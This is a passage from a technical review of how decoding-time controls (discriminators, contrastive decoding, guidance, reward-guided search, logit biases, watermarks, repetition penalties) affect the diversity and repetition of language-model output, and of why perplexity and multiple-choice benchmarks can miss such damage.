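p'(x) ∝ p(x)^α · c(x)^(λβ)

Here c(x) is the probability that the reply has the wanted attribute if x comes next, and λ is the overall control strength. The exponents are

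α = 1 + 1/(1 + H_model) and β = 1 + 1/(1 + H_attribute)

where the two entropies are those of the model's probabilities and of the attribute probabilities across the top candidates. If the model is certain of the next word, α is 2, and it approaches 1 as the model becomes less certain. The model therefore has more influence where grammar leaves little choice, and the attribute has more influence elsewhere.

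To support this idea, Shin and colleagues found that a small dialogue model's entropy averaged 3.0 for prepositions and similar words and 5.0 for adjectives. But these entropies give exponents of 1.25 and 1.17, which are almost the same. ECO therefore changes the balance noticeably only when the model is close to certain.

The experiments tested three existing discriminator methods, FUDGE, Director and DASC, with and without ECO. In each case, λ was adjusted until the grammar score matched that of the uncontrolled model. The table shows the results for controlling emotion in everyday conversations, using a model with 176 million parameters.

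| Method | Correct emotion | Dist-1 | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| FUDGE | 77.0% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| FUDGE + ECO | 81.0% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Director | 79.9% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Director + ECO | 82.8% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DASC | 74.7% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| DASC + ECO | 75.7% | 0.58 | 0.71 |

ECO improved control in every case but barely changed distinct-n, so it left the existing loss of diversity in place. Director and DASC lowered Dist-2 by 0.06, even though their grammar scores matched the uncontrolled model's. Shorter replies might account for some of this drop.

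Results on newer and larger models are mixed. With Llama 2 7B on the same conversations, adding ECO to Director left Dist-1 at 0.35 and Dist-2 at 0.80. The paper lists a Dist-2 of 0.08 for Llama without control, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.80.

On conversations about booking hotels, trains and restaurants, Shin and colleagues measured several small drops in distinct-n with ECO, although they say it caused no loss of diversity. The largest drop came when they controlled emotion and type of reply together. Llama's Dist-2 was 0.60 without control, 0.58 with Director and 0.55 with ECO added. ECO also improved control the most in this test, by 6 percentage points for emotion and 5 for type of reply. The paper gives no confidence intervals for distinct-n, so a drop of 0.03 may be partly due to chance.

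Human raters scored how interesting the replies were, with instructions to mark down repetitive or generic ones, such as a constant "That's great!". ECO raised Director's average score from 2.96 to 3.16 out of 5 for emotion and from 2.93 to 3.41 for type of reply. Distinct-n changed by at most 0.01 in both cases. Raters may have noticed an improvement that word counts did not reflect, but there were only three raters and ten conversations per attribute value.

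All these runs used greedy decoding, so they don't measure diversity across samples. Sampling might well reveal a further loss of diversity. ECO raises the model's probabilities to a power between 1 and 2, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature between 1 and 0.5. This sharpens the model's distribution at every step, most of all where it was already narrow.

### Contrastive decoding in newer models

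So far the evidence is mostly about losses, but subtracting an "amateur", as contrastive decoding does, can reduce repetition.

Zheng and Li (2026), in *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models*, tested this on Qwen3-8B with an amateur that isn't given the latest token. If the text so far is "The new library opened on", the amateur predicts the next word from "The new library opened". Its predictions rely on general patterns, and subtracting them should favour words that fit the immediate context. The formula is the same as for DExperts without an expert, with the amateur in place of the anti-expert.

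They compared it with greedy decoding and with DoLa, which uses predictions from one of the model's earlier layers as the amateur. The texts were continuations of Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Strength a | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | rep-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | – | 0.110 | 0.328 | 0.358 |
| DoLa | – | 0.115 | 0.368 | 0.304 |
| Temporal Guidance | 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.338 | 0.337 |
| Temporal Guidance | 0.2 | 0.127 | 0.394 | 0.253 |
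| Temporal Guidance | 0.3 | 0.132 | 0.417 | 0.204 |

Repetition fell with each increase in strength, by 43% overall. This agrees with the argument that subtracting a model counteracts loops if that model reinforces repetition more strongly than the main model does. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 90.7% without the contrast and between 90.4% and 90.7% at these strengths. The problems and the Wikipedia texts are different tasks, but testing the method only on GSM8K would have given no reason to suspect a large effect on repetition.

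The same algebra can therefore have opposite effects. Without an expert, DExperts probably narrowed GPT-2's vocabulary, whereas this contrast made Qwen's text less repetitive. But the two experiments differ in more than the subtracted model. DExperts used sampling and a strength of 2, while Zheng and Li used greedy decoding and strengths up to 0.3. Greedy text is very repetitive to begin with, so it has a lot of room to improve. Zheng and Li's experiment also can't show whether sampled continuations would become more alike.

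The choice of amateur also matters. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, DoLa's output broke down, and its score on a set of basic programming problems fell from 42.6% to 24.8% even with a repetition penalty of 1.2. Zheng and Li tested standard contrastive decoding, with a separate small model as the amateur, only on benchmarks, so their repetition results don't cover the best-known version of the method.

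### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance uses the model's own predictions without the prompt as the anti-expert. The method comes from image generation, where it is known to trade diversity for closer agreement with the prompt, as *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* notes.

The entropy formula suggests that text should usually behave the same way. Let z be the logits with the prompt and u the logits without it. Guidance adds a(z − u) to z, so at a strength of zero,

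dH/da = −Cov(z, z − u) = Cov(z, u) − Var(z)

Entropy falls unless the covariance is greater than the variance of z, which can happen only if the logits vary more without the prompt than with it. This might occur if the unprompted model is very confident about the same tokens. Normally a prompt makes a model more certain, and guidance then narrows its choices further.

*Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) applies a similar analysis to diffusion models for text, which fill in or revise many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right. It also concludes that guidance typically lowers entropy, except when the covariance between the two sets of logits is low. The formula gives the same condition when guidance starts from the unprompted model.

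For models that write one token at a time, the most direct measurement is still the drop in average entropy that Sanchez and colleagues found in 2023, but it describes single steps rather than finished texts. More recent work has adapted guidance without settling whether finished texts also become less diverse. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) uses guidance to make models follow a developer's standing instructions more closely. It also excludes tokens that are unlikely under the prompted model, which leaves even fewer to choose from.

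Guidance can also increase diversity if the prompts are chosen for that purpose. *G2* (2025) contrasts the original prompt with two others, one written to encourage variety and one to avoid duplicates, to make the output more diverse while keeping its quality. Whether a contrast narrows the output therefore depends on how its two sides differ.

### Reward-guided decoding

A reward model scores a text for some quality, such as helpfulness, and several methods use this score during decoding. ARGS (2024) is one of the simplest. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes how it takes the language model's most likely next tokens (25 in that paper's tests), scores the text with each one added, and adds the weighted reward to that token's logit. The greedy version then picks the token with the highest total. It always gives the same answer to the same prompt,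 so its cross-sample diversity is zero, however varied the text within each answer is.

Methods that sample can preserve more variety, and the shape of the reward affects the result. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers to a political question. The base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Using these values as rewards at a strength of 1 raises the neutral answer's probability to only 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

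The control raises the probability of the less likely answer, so entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 0.78 and then 0.89. A much larger reward gap would bring entropy back down, because the neutral answer would have nearly all the probability.

Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the best choice for the user is to give the maximum to every answer above a threshold and zero to every answer below it. All answers above the threshold then get the same reward, so their relative odds stay as they were in the base model, which helps preserve diversity. An ordinary reward keeps favouring the highest-scoring answer, even among answers that are all good enough. The proof applies to complete answers, however, and real decoders only approximate it. The team tested the idea on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B and measured diversity by counting repeated n-grams, as ARGS does.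 This count can detect loops, but it wouldn't show whether the variety among good answers was preserved.

Other methods choose between longer pieces of text. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) sample several candidates for each block of a response and keep the one with the highest reward. They sample more candidates for the early blocks, for instance six for the first, then three, two and one. Since the opening often sets the direction of a response, this could make repeated responses to one prompt more alike. They measure diversity with Dist-2 over a whole set of responses. If those responses answer many different prompts, differences between the prompts could easily hide this effect.

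*Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) reports self-BLEU and the entropy of the words within each text. But its scores come from steering models that turn random noise into a whole passage at once, so they may not carry over to models that choose one token at a time.

The table lists the measures each team used.

| Paper | Type of control | Distinct-n | Repetition within a text | Self-BLEU |
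|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Experts, discriminators | Dist-1 to Dist-3 | No | No |
| Zhong and colleagues | Experts, discriminators | Dist-1 to Dist-3 | No | No |
| Shin and colleagues | Discriminators | Dist-1, Dist-2 | No | No |
| Zheng and Li | Contrastive decoding | Dist-1, Dist-2 | rep-4 | No |
| Quamar and colleagues | Reward-guided search | Dist-2 | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward-guided decoding | No | Repeated n-grams | No |
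| Sargood and colleagues | Reward steering of whole passages | No | Word entropy | Yes |

Self-BLEU between continuations of one prompt would be pointless for the methods that use greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues had 25 samples per prompt and Zhong and colleagues had 50 or more, so both groups could have calculated self-BLEU and rep-4 from text they had already generated.

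## What the measures show for logit biases and token penalties

GeDi and DExperts recalculate their scores at every step, so they can raise a word's probability in one sentence and lower it in the next. A simple logit bias depends less on context. Developers can add a fixed number to the logit of every word on a list, add it only where the word already fits, or subtract a number from the logits of words that the text has already used. Researchers have often tested how well such biases control the output, but have rarely measured diversity, except when testing penalties on repeated words.

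### Fixed biases on word lists

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic text from language models, tested a fixed bias called vocabulary shifting on GPT-2. The method uses labelled text to learn how strongly each token is associated with toxic and non-toxic writing. It then changes each logit to

z'(x) = z(x) + β W(x)·t

where W(x) holds the token's associations, t selects the non-toxic direction and β is the control strength, which was 3 in all the experiments. The study also tried a word filter, which gives every word on a list of slurs and swearwords a probability of zero.

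A ban disturbs the model more when the banned words were more likely. If their total probability was m, the ban moves the next-token distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of −ln(1 − m). Banning slurs with a total probability of 0.1% gives a divergence of 0.001 nats, which is probably too little to affect diversity, while banning a list that covers 30% of the probability gives 0.36 nats.

Banning tokens to suppress a long list of phrases can seriously damage writing quality. In *Antislop* (2025), a project to remove overused phrases from model writing, token bans aimed at 8,000 patterns cut a writing-quality score to 28 out of 100. A phrase usually spans several tokens, so banning one of them also removes harmless words that contain it. The project's own sampler suppressed all the listed patterns and scored slightly above the baseline, which suggests that the score fell because of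 the token bans and not the loss of the phrases.

But that score measures quality, not diversity. Nobody seems to have published distinct-n or self-BLEU scores for vocabulary shifting or word filters that compare the same prompts with the bias on and off. The earlier calculation, in which a constant bias raised a 1% token to 60% of the text, is therefore untested for these methods.

### SWAI: a bias on plausible words

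SWAI, the method of An and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. Count how often each token occurs in text with the target style and in other text.
2. Subtract the token's log-odds in the other text from its log-odds in the target text, with some smoothing for rare tokens, and divide by the standard error of the difference. The result is the token's score.
3. While generating, take the model's 100 most likely next tokens and add 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores.
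4. Sample the next token as usual.

For elementary-level news articles, the highest-scoring tokens include "people", "very" and the full stop, so the bias probably shortens sentences and simplifies the vocabulary. For advanced articles, the highest-scoring tokens include "being", "as" and "by".

Dividing by the standard error favours common words. Suppose a word occurs 200 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary text and 100 times in 200,000 tokens of other text. It is four times as frequent in the elementary text, and its score is about 11. A word that occurs twice in the elementary text and once in the other text has the same ratio but a score of about 1. If the model also gives the common words higher probabilities in context, the bias will lower entropy from the start.

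The narrowing at each step should be moderate, because half the candidates get the same bias and so keep their odds relative to one another. If that half starts with 50% of the probability, a bias of 1.5 at the tests' temperature of 0.8 raises its share to 87%. Entropy then falls by about 0.43 bits, assuming the two halves are equally varied. But SWAI favours the same kinds of words at every step and in every sample, so the effect on whole texts could be larger.

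An and colleagues chose a bias of 1.5 because reading-level accuracy peaked at that value in their sweep. They attribute the decline at stronger biases to less plausible words that make the text less coherent. Repetition might also have contributed, but they did not measure it.

The next table compares SWAI with asking for the style in the prompt. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions, so prompting is a weak baseline.

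| Task | Model | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, SWAI | Perplexity, prompt | Perplexity, SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 85% | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Reading level | Llama 3.2 1B | 29% | 71% | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| Politeness | Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 77% | 18.6 | 25.9 |
| Politeness | Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 79% | 38.8 | 31.9 |

Perplexity fell in three of the four tests, which could mean that the text became more fluent or just more predictable. An and colleagues note that the bias promoted repeated words such as "other" and "forest" in one elementary-level sample, which contains the sentence "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa". A single hand-picked sample can't show how common such repetition is.

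Their other measures are classification statistics and human judgements of reading level, none of which measures diversity. The closest is the share of each text made up of words typical of the target style, which rose under SWAI while the shares for other styles stayed level or fell. This confirms that the vocabulary shifted, but it can't show whether the vocabulary narrowed, because a text that uses "people" 20 times gets the same share as one that uses 20 different simple words.

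### Watermarks as evidence about biases

Some watermarks offer better evidence because they bias word choice regardless of meaning. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise a model's output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) creates one by adding a constant to the logits of a "green list", a pseudorandomly chosen part of the vocabulary. The paper plots watermark strength against perplexity and warns that a stronger watermark may distort the text.

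*Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) also measured diversity. Its method hides a message in the text, one bit per token. At each step, it uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into two halves, and the next bit of the message determines which half gets a bias of 6. That multiplies the odds of the chosen half by about 400.

The paper compares watermarked and ordinary 200-token texts, about 7,000 of each from Llama 2 7B and 150 of each from Mistral 7B Instruct. With both models, the watermark raised Dist-1 and Dist-2 and reduced trigram repetition. The paper plots these scores without giving averages, so the size of the change is unclear. On Llama, median perplexity rose from 4.22 to 9.58.

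The result depends on the baseline. The watermarked text came from greedy decoding after the bias was applied, but the paper doesn't report how the team generated the ordinary text for the diversity test. If they also used greedy decoding for that text, it was probably repetitive and easy to beat on diversity.

In this watermark, the message keeps changing which half of the vocabulary gets the bias. If the message bits are random, the chance that all five tokens of a repeated five-token phrase get the bias is only 1 in 32, which helps to break loops. A fixed word list favours the same words every time, so it might reinforce loops instead.

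The size of a bias also predicts its effect poorly. *Watermarkability* (2026) applied a bias of 20 under six rules for choosing the favoured words. Perplexity rose to between 3.6 and 13.2 times its original value on Qwen3-8B, but was between 0.9 and 3.7 times its original value on the much smaller OPT-125M.

Other watermarks change the random draw instead of adding a bias, so their diversity losses are not evidence about biases. *GumbelSoft* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that one common type always gives the same output for the same prompt. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) reports that one version of its sampling method lowered both diversity and perplexity, and links the lower perplexity partly to repeated n-grams.

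Janas and colleagues measure only variety within each text and don't report self-BLEU, so it is still unclear whether biasing part of the vocabulary makes repeated samples more alike.

### Penalties on words already used

Penalties for repetition are logit biases that change as the text grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formulas. The repetition penalty θ, typically 1.1 to 1.3, applies to every token that has already appeared:

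- z'(x) = z(x)/θ if the logit is positive
- z'(x) = θ z(x) if the logit is negative

Both lower the logit. Dividing a negative logit would raise it, which is why the formula has two cases.

The frequency penalty f and the presence penalty g are subtracted instead:

z'(x) = z(x) − f · count(x) − g · seen(x)

Here count(x) is the number of times token x has appeared, and seen(x) is 1 if it has appeared and 0 otherwise. All three penalties counteract self-reinforcement by making repeated tokens less likely, but only the frequency penalty grows with each repetition.

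Token penalties can also suppress the correct word. Suppose a text mentions that a library is in Leeds and later reaches "The library's address is 4 Park Row,". The model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.90 and "York", which has not appeared, 0.10. If the logit of "Leeds" is 18, a repetition penalty of 1.2 lowers it to 15 and its probability to 0.31, so the model will probably give the wrong city.

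The damage depends on the absolute size of the logits, even though the softmax depends only on the differences between them. If the logit of "Leeds" were 3, with the same gap to "York", the same penalty would lower the probability of "Leeds" only to 0.85. A penalty of 1.2 can therefore do much more damage in one model than in another.

Zhu and colleagues measured the adverse effects on GPT-2 XL. Their diversity score combines repetition rates for n-grams of several lengths, and a score of 100 means no repetition. The table gives MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human text, on a scale of 0 to 100.

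| Decoding | Diversity | MAUVE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.1 | 27.0 | 94.3 |
| Greedy with repetition penalty | 99.5 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| Penalty decoding | 98.7 | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| Nucleus sampling | 91.8 | 94.5 | 92.0 |

The ordinary repetition penalty gave the highest diversity score, but its text was less like human writing than text from nucleus sampling. People repeat names and everyday words, so a text with almost no repetition can be unnatural. The penalty also shortened the text. It lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, which makes the end-of-text token more likely because that token has not appeared yet.

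Penalty decoding, Zhu and colleagues' method, penalises only tokens from a recent window, such as the last 100, and discourages early endings. These changes recovered the length and the resemblance to human text, with almost no loss of diversity. The table doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

None of these scores measures how often a penalty removes a name or a required term. Measuring this would require a test in which the correct text must repeat particular words.

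### When a penalty causes loops

Stronger penalties don't always reduce repetition. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models on science and mathematics questions, with up to 24,000 tokens per answer. At low temperatures, up to about 4% of answers still looped with the repetition penalty at its best setting. At the worst settings tested, QwQ-32B looped on 87% of the science questions with a repetition penalty and on 60% with a frequency penalty.

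Much of the problem with the frequency penalty arises in long answers, because the penalty grows each time a token is repeated. A token that makes up 5% of the text has appeared 100 times after 2,000 tokens. A frequency penalty of 0.3 then subtracts 30 from its logit, which effectively bans it. Ginart and colleagues found that the model repeated one token until the penalty became too high, then switched to another and repeated that. The repetition penalty doesn't grow this way, but a high setting can suppress spaces and full stops from the start.

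Their alternative penalises repeated phrases. It searches the last 512 tokens for a match to the most recent text and gives the lowest adjustment to a token that would extend the match. A token absent from those 512 gets the highest adjustment. At their recommended strength, the two adjustments differ by about 2.7 logits, which changes the odds by a factor of about 15. The method nearly eliminated loops without lowering accuracy, but the team did not measure diversity across samples.

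Penalties on single tokens can also have no effect. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of only 256 bytes. The common bytes all appear within a few steps, so a presence penalty lowers all their logits by the same amount and leaves their relative odds unchanged. Neither a presence nor a frequency penalty stopped the model's loops.

### Reweighting to make samples differ

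Penalties usually look back only within one text. OverRIDE, which Shi and Pan (2026), in *Diverse Text Decoding via Iterative Reweighting*, developed, looks back at earlier answers to the same prompt. After each answer, it trains a small addition to the model's output layer to predict that answer. The next answer then comes from

p'(x) ∝ p(x) (p(x)/q(x))^a

where p is the original model and q is the version trained on earlier answers. This is the formula for DExperts without an expert, with q as the anti-expert, but it causes little sharpening because q stays close to p.

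Shi and Pan measured similarity between programs with CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares the structure of code. They averaged it over all pairs of answers, so it works much like self-BLEU. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 164 programming problems, with top-p 0.9.

| Decoding | CodeBLEU between answers | Solved within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6 | 0.754 | 81.4% |
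| Temperature 0.6 + OverRIDE | 0.610 | 86.4% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.666 | 85.5% |
| Temperature 1 + OverRIDE | 0.578 | 88.5% |

The OverRIDE results are good evidence that reweighting can raise cross-sample diversity. At a temperature of 0.6, OverRIDE made the answers more varied than raising the temperature to 1 did, and the model solved slightly more problems. On competition mathematics, the changes at 0.6 were much smaller. The average cosine similarity between answers fell from 0.950 to 0.936, and the share of problems solved within ten attempts rose from 86.8% to 87.3%.

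Success within ten attempts can rise even if the average answer gets worse, because one correct answer is enough. In Shi and Pan's example, a question about the cost of lunch, ordinary sampling produced four correct answers, but with OverRIDE two of the four replies were that an AI does not eat lunch. The average similarity fell from 0.927 to 0.626, so these useless replies increased the measured diversity.

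Stronger reweighting kept making the mathematics answers less similar, but success peaked at a strength of 0.8 for Qwen and 0.4 for Mistral 7B. Shi and Pan also report that high strengths cause repetitive text, but did not measure how often this happens. OverRIDE can therefore make answers differ more from one another while adding repetition within each one, and the average similarity between answers would not show that repetition.

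## Whether the measures reveal what perplexity and benchmarks miss

Repetition and sameness need their own measures because perplexity and benchmarks can miss them. Repetition usually lowers perplexity, and many benchmarks don't include writing long texts.

### Why repeated text gets a low perplexity

Output perplexity is averaged over tokens, and a scoring model can easily predict a passage that already appears in its context. Suppose a passage has a perplexity of 20 when it first appears and 1.2 each time it is repeated. The perplexity of the whole text is the geometric mean, which is 4.9 if the passage appears twice, 2.4 if it appears four times and 1.6 if it appears ten times. Lower perplexity counts as better, so the score improves even though the repetition makes the text worse.

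Holtzman and colleagues provided the original evidence in 2019, when they showed that greedy decoding produced looping text with far lower perplexity than human writing. They concluded that the best decoding method produces text whose perplexity is close to that of human text, not as low as possible.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for diffusion language models. They built collections of 512 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, from real web pages, damaged them in known ways, and scored the results with GPT-2 Large. The table also gives the average entropy of the words within each text, which researchers often report alongside perplexity as a check on diversity.

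| Collection | Perplexity | Entropy within each text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One text copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| Texts that start again halfway through | 4.63 | 5.264 |
| Unrelated passages joined together | 11.51 | 5.596 |
| 205 repetitive texts and 307 joined ones | 11.32 | 5.437 |

Every damaged collection has a better perplexity than the real texts. In the second row, the copying itself doesn't affect either score, because both are averages over separate texts. The perplexity is low because the team chose an unusually predictable passage to copy. In the third row, the repetition itself lowers the perplexity. If the first half of each text is about as predictable as real text, the second half must have a perplexity of about 1.4 to bring the total down to 4.63.

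The mixture in the last row has almost exactly the same average entropy as real text, because the low entropy of the repetitive texts offsets the high entropy of the joined texts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues also prove a more general result for texts of equal length. A generator that only ever produces three texts from a collection, in the right proportions, can match the whole collection's perplexity and average entropy. Larger samples don't reveal the difference, because they only measure the same two averages more precisely.

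These collections are artificial, but researchers have seen the same effect in ordinary model output. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) excluded looping text from one analysis partly because its perplexity was surprisingly low. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a study of methods for controlling models, compared the perplexities of several continuations. Of the two with the lowest perplexity, one consisted of repetitions and the other was well formed but very simple.

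### Why multiple-choice benchmarks miss it

The MMLU benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. *UniDetox* gives the model one or three solved examples and a new question, then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. The model doesn't write any text, so the test can't detect repetition. It can't detect a loss of diversity either, because each question has only one correct answer.

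The scoring can also miss narrowing in the next-token distribution. Suppose a model gives the options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Tripling its logits changes these to 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. Entropy falls from 1.85 bits to 1.28, but A is still the most likely answer, so the benchmark score stays the same. Any control that sharpens the distribution without changing the order of the options will also leave the score unchanged. The arithmetic is more complicated for answers longer than one token, since the model assigns them a probability in several steps.

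Benchmarks that require long answers can detect loops, but they don't measure how varied the correct answers are. They may also miss loops that are rare or that occur on tasks they don't include. Ginart and colleagues document a loop in Cursor, a programming tool, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. They describe such failures as uncommon.

### Perplexity, diversity and MMLU in one experiment

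*UniDetox* is useful here because it reports all three kinds of score for the same models. It computes perplexity with LLaMA2-7B. In the table, "DExperts" refers to the version without an expert, run at a strength of 1.8 on OPT-6.7B and 1.5 on the other two models.

| Model | Method | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-3 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | No control | 17.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 34.36% |
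| OPT-6.7B | DExperts | 28.19 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 35.40% |
| OPT-6.7B | LM-Steer | 24.69 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 30.83% |
| LLaMA2-7B | No control | 8.56 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 41.74% |
| LLaMA2-7B | DExperts | 9.91 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 39.71% |
| LLaMA2-7B | LM-Steer | 10.18 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 40.82% |
| Falcon-7B | No control | 10.69 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 39.32% |
| Falcon-7B | DExperts | 28.71 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 37.88% |
| Falcon-7B | LM-Steer | 29.05 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 34.75% |

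On OPT-6.7B, DExperts raised the MMLU score by a percentage point, while Dist-3 fell by 14% and perplexity rose by 63%. The MMLU score therefore did not reflect the damage, but perplexity and Dist-3 both did.

The rise in MMLU probably isn't a real improvement. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and a difference of one point could be due to chance. OPT-6.7B also scores only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing, so its score can't fall much before reaching that level.

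With DExperts on LLaMA2-7B, perplexity rose by 16%, Dist-3 fell by 9% and MMLU fell by two points, so all three measures got worse. Distinct-n helps identify the kind of damage, but perplexity and MMLU would have been enough to raise suspicion. LLaMA2-7B also scored its own text here, which may explain its low perplexities.

LM-Steer, the other method in the table, changes the embedding that represents each token in the model. With e(x) as the embedding, W as a matrix learned from toxic text and ε as the control strength, the new embedding is

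e'(x) = e(x) − ε W e(x)

If the model uses these embeddings to compute its logits, each logit is h · e(x), where h is the final hidden state, and the change subtracts ε h · W e(x) from it. LM-Steer is then a form of logit control whose score depends on the context.

On OPT-6.7B, LM-Steer scores better than DExperts on Dist-3 but almost five points worse on MMLU. However, the perplexity limit in *UniDetox* led to a very weak setting for LM-Steer on this model, and the output was hardly less toxic than before. On LLaMA2-7B, where LM-Steer did reduce toxicity, it lowered Dist-3 by 18% and MMLU by less than a point.

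Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, report similar results for DExperts on OPT-6.7B. Perplexity rose from 16.67 to 26.71, Dist-3 fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and MMLU rose from 34.10% to 35.62%. However, their perplexity, distinct-n and MMLU scores for DExperts on GPT-2 XL are identical to those in *UniDetox*. They may have copied some of the earlier results, so the two papers shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

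### Could shorter text explain the gap?

Under DExperts and LM-Steer, Dist-3 fell on all three larger models, but Dist-1 hardly changed or even rose. Shorter output is an obvious possible explanation.

The scores in *UniDetox* seem to count the prompt, which makes them even more sensitive to length. With L words per continuation, the earlier calculation for an 18-word prompt and 25 continuations becomes

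Dist-3 ≤ (16 + 25L) / (25(18 + L))

This maximum is 0.44 for 13 words and 0.38 for 10, exactly the scores for OPT-6.7B without control and with DExperts. Losing three words per continuation could therefore explain the whole drop, even if no phrase occurred more often. On LLaMA2-7B, losing about two words would be enough.

Length alone doesn't explain Dist-1, though. When Dist-1 includes the prompt, shorter continuations should lower it as well, because the repeated prompt makes up more of the pool. It stayed at 0.25 on OPT-6.7B, so a larger share of the words in the continuations must have been distinct. The higher perplexity fits this, since less common words are harder to predict. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* points out that short texts also tend to have higher perplexity, because each new word has less context before it.

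So the control may have made OPT-6.7B write shorter text with rarer words, without making it more repetitive. This makes the drop in Dist-3 weak evidence of lost diversity. It's still good evidence that MMLU did not detect a change in the text, because perplexity and Dist-3 both changed a lot while the MMLU score did not fall.

### Better perplexity and less variety after fine-tuning

In *UniDetox*, perplexity and diversity diverge most under the paper's own method, which fine-tunes a model on 640 specially generated texts. At the higher of two learning rates, the perplexity of Falcon-7B's output improved from 10.69 to 7.85, while Dist-3 fell from 0.46 to 0.25 and Dist-1 from 0.26 to 0.14. MMLU also fell, from 39.3% to 34.0%.

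Shorter text can't be the main cause this time. By the formula above, the continuations would need to average about five words, but the five Falcon-7B examples in *UniDetox* average 14. One of them copies the prompt almost exactly.

The LLaMA2-7B examples show what such a loss can look like. All five continue the prompt with "and that's a", and two of them go on to "shame" and then "There is a huge". Each is reasonably fluent by itself. Fine-tuning improved this model's perplexity from 8.56 to 7.70 but lowered its Dist-3 from 0.45 to 0.27. Two of the OPT-6.7B examples match GPT-2 XL examples word for word, which suggests that either fine-tuning made the two models write the same text or someone made a copying error.

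The fine-tuning results show that perplexity and diversity can move in opposite directions, but they aren't evidence about the damage from decoding-time control, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The results for Air-Decoding, where diversity fell while perplexity stayed stable, are more relevant to decoding-time control.

### When perplexity rises and distinct-n stays the same

Perplexity and benchmark scores can also worsen while diversity scores barely change. Task Arithmetic, another method that *UniDetox* tested, fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text, calculates how the weights changed, and subtracts a fraction of that change from the original weights. On Falcon-7B, this raised perplexity from 10.69 to 32.71 and lowered MMLU from 39.3% to 29.9%, not far above guessing. Yet Dist-2 and Dist-3 stayed at 0.43 and 0.46, and Dist-1 fell only from 0.26 to 0.24.

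Length doesn't explain this gap either. A Dist-3 of 0.46 requires continuations of about 14 words, and the 20-token limit keeps them from being much longer. The text therefore stayed about the same length and became harder to predict without becoming more repetitive. Distinct-n scores a jumble of words as highly as a good sentence, so it can't detect this kind of damage.

Task Arithmetic edits weights, but the same pattern occurs under decoding-time control. When Liu and colleagues tested GeDi, perplexity more than doubled and distinct-n barely changed.

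A higher perplexity isn't always a sign of damage. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* compared several continuations, and the one with the highest perplexity was well formed. It was short and used "carrot" to describe a sound, a use to which the scoring model assigned a low probability. A method that makes a model write more inventively could raise perplexity in the same way.

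### Reading the measures together

The next table lists what common combinations of results suggest when a model with decoding-time control is compared with the same model without it. Most combinations have more than one possible cause, so these interpretations are starting points for an investigation.

| Perplexity | Repetition and diversity | Benchmark | Likely explanation | What to check next |
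|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | rep-4 rises | Any result | Loops | Long texts, with any repetition penalty off |
| Falls or stays level | rep-4 level, self-BLEU rises | Level | Continuations have become more alike | All the continuations of a few prompts |
| Rises | Dist-3 falls, Dist-1 level | Level | Shorter text, or repeated phrases among rarer words | Scores on text cut to equal length |
| Rises | Level | Level | Unusual wording, good or bad | Human ratings of fluency |
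| Rises | Level | Falls | Incoherent text and general damage to the model | Human ratings and a weaker setting |
| Level | Level | Falls | Lost knowledge, or a shift in how the model ranks answers | The questions it newly gets wrong |
| Level | Level | Level | No damage that these tests can detect, or two kinds that cancel out | The spread of scores across texts |

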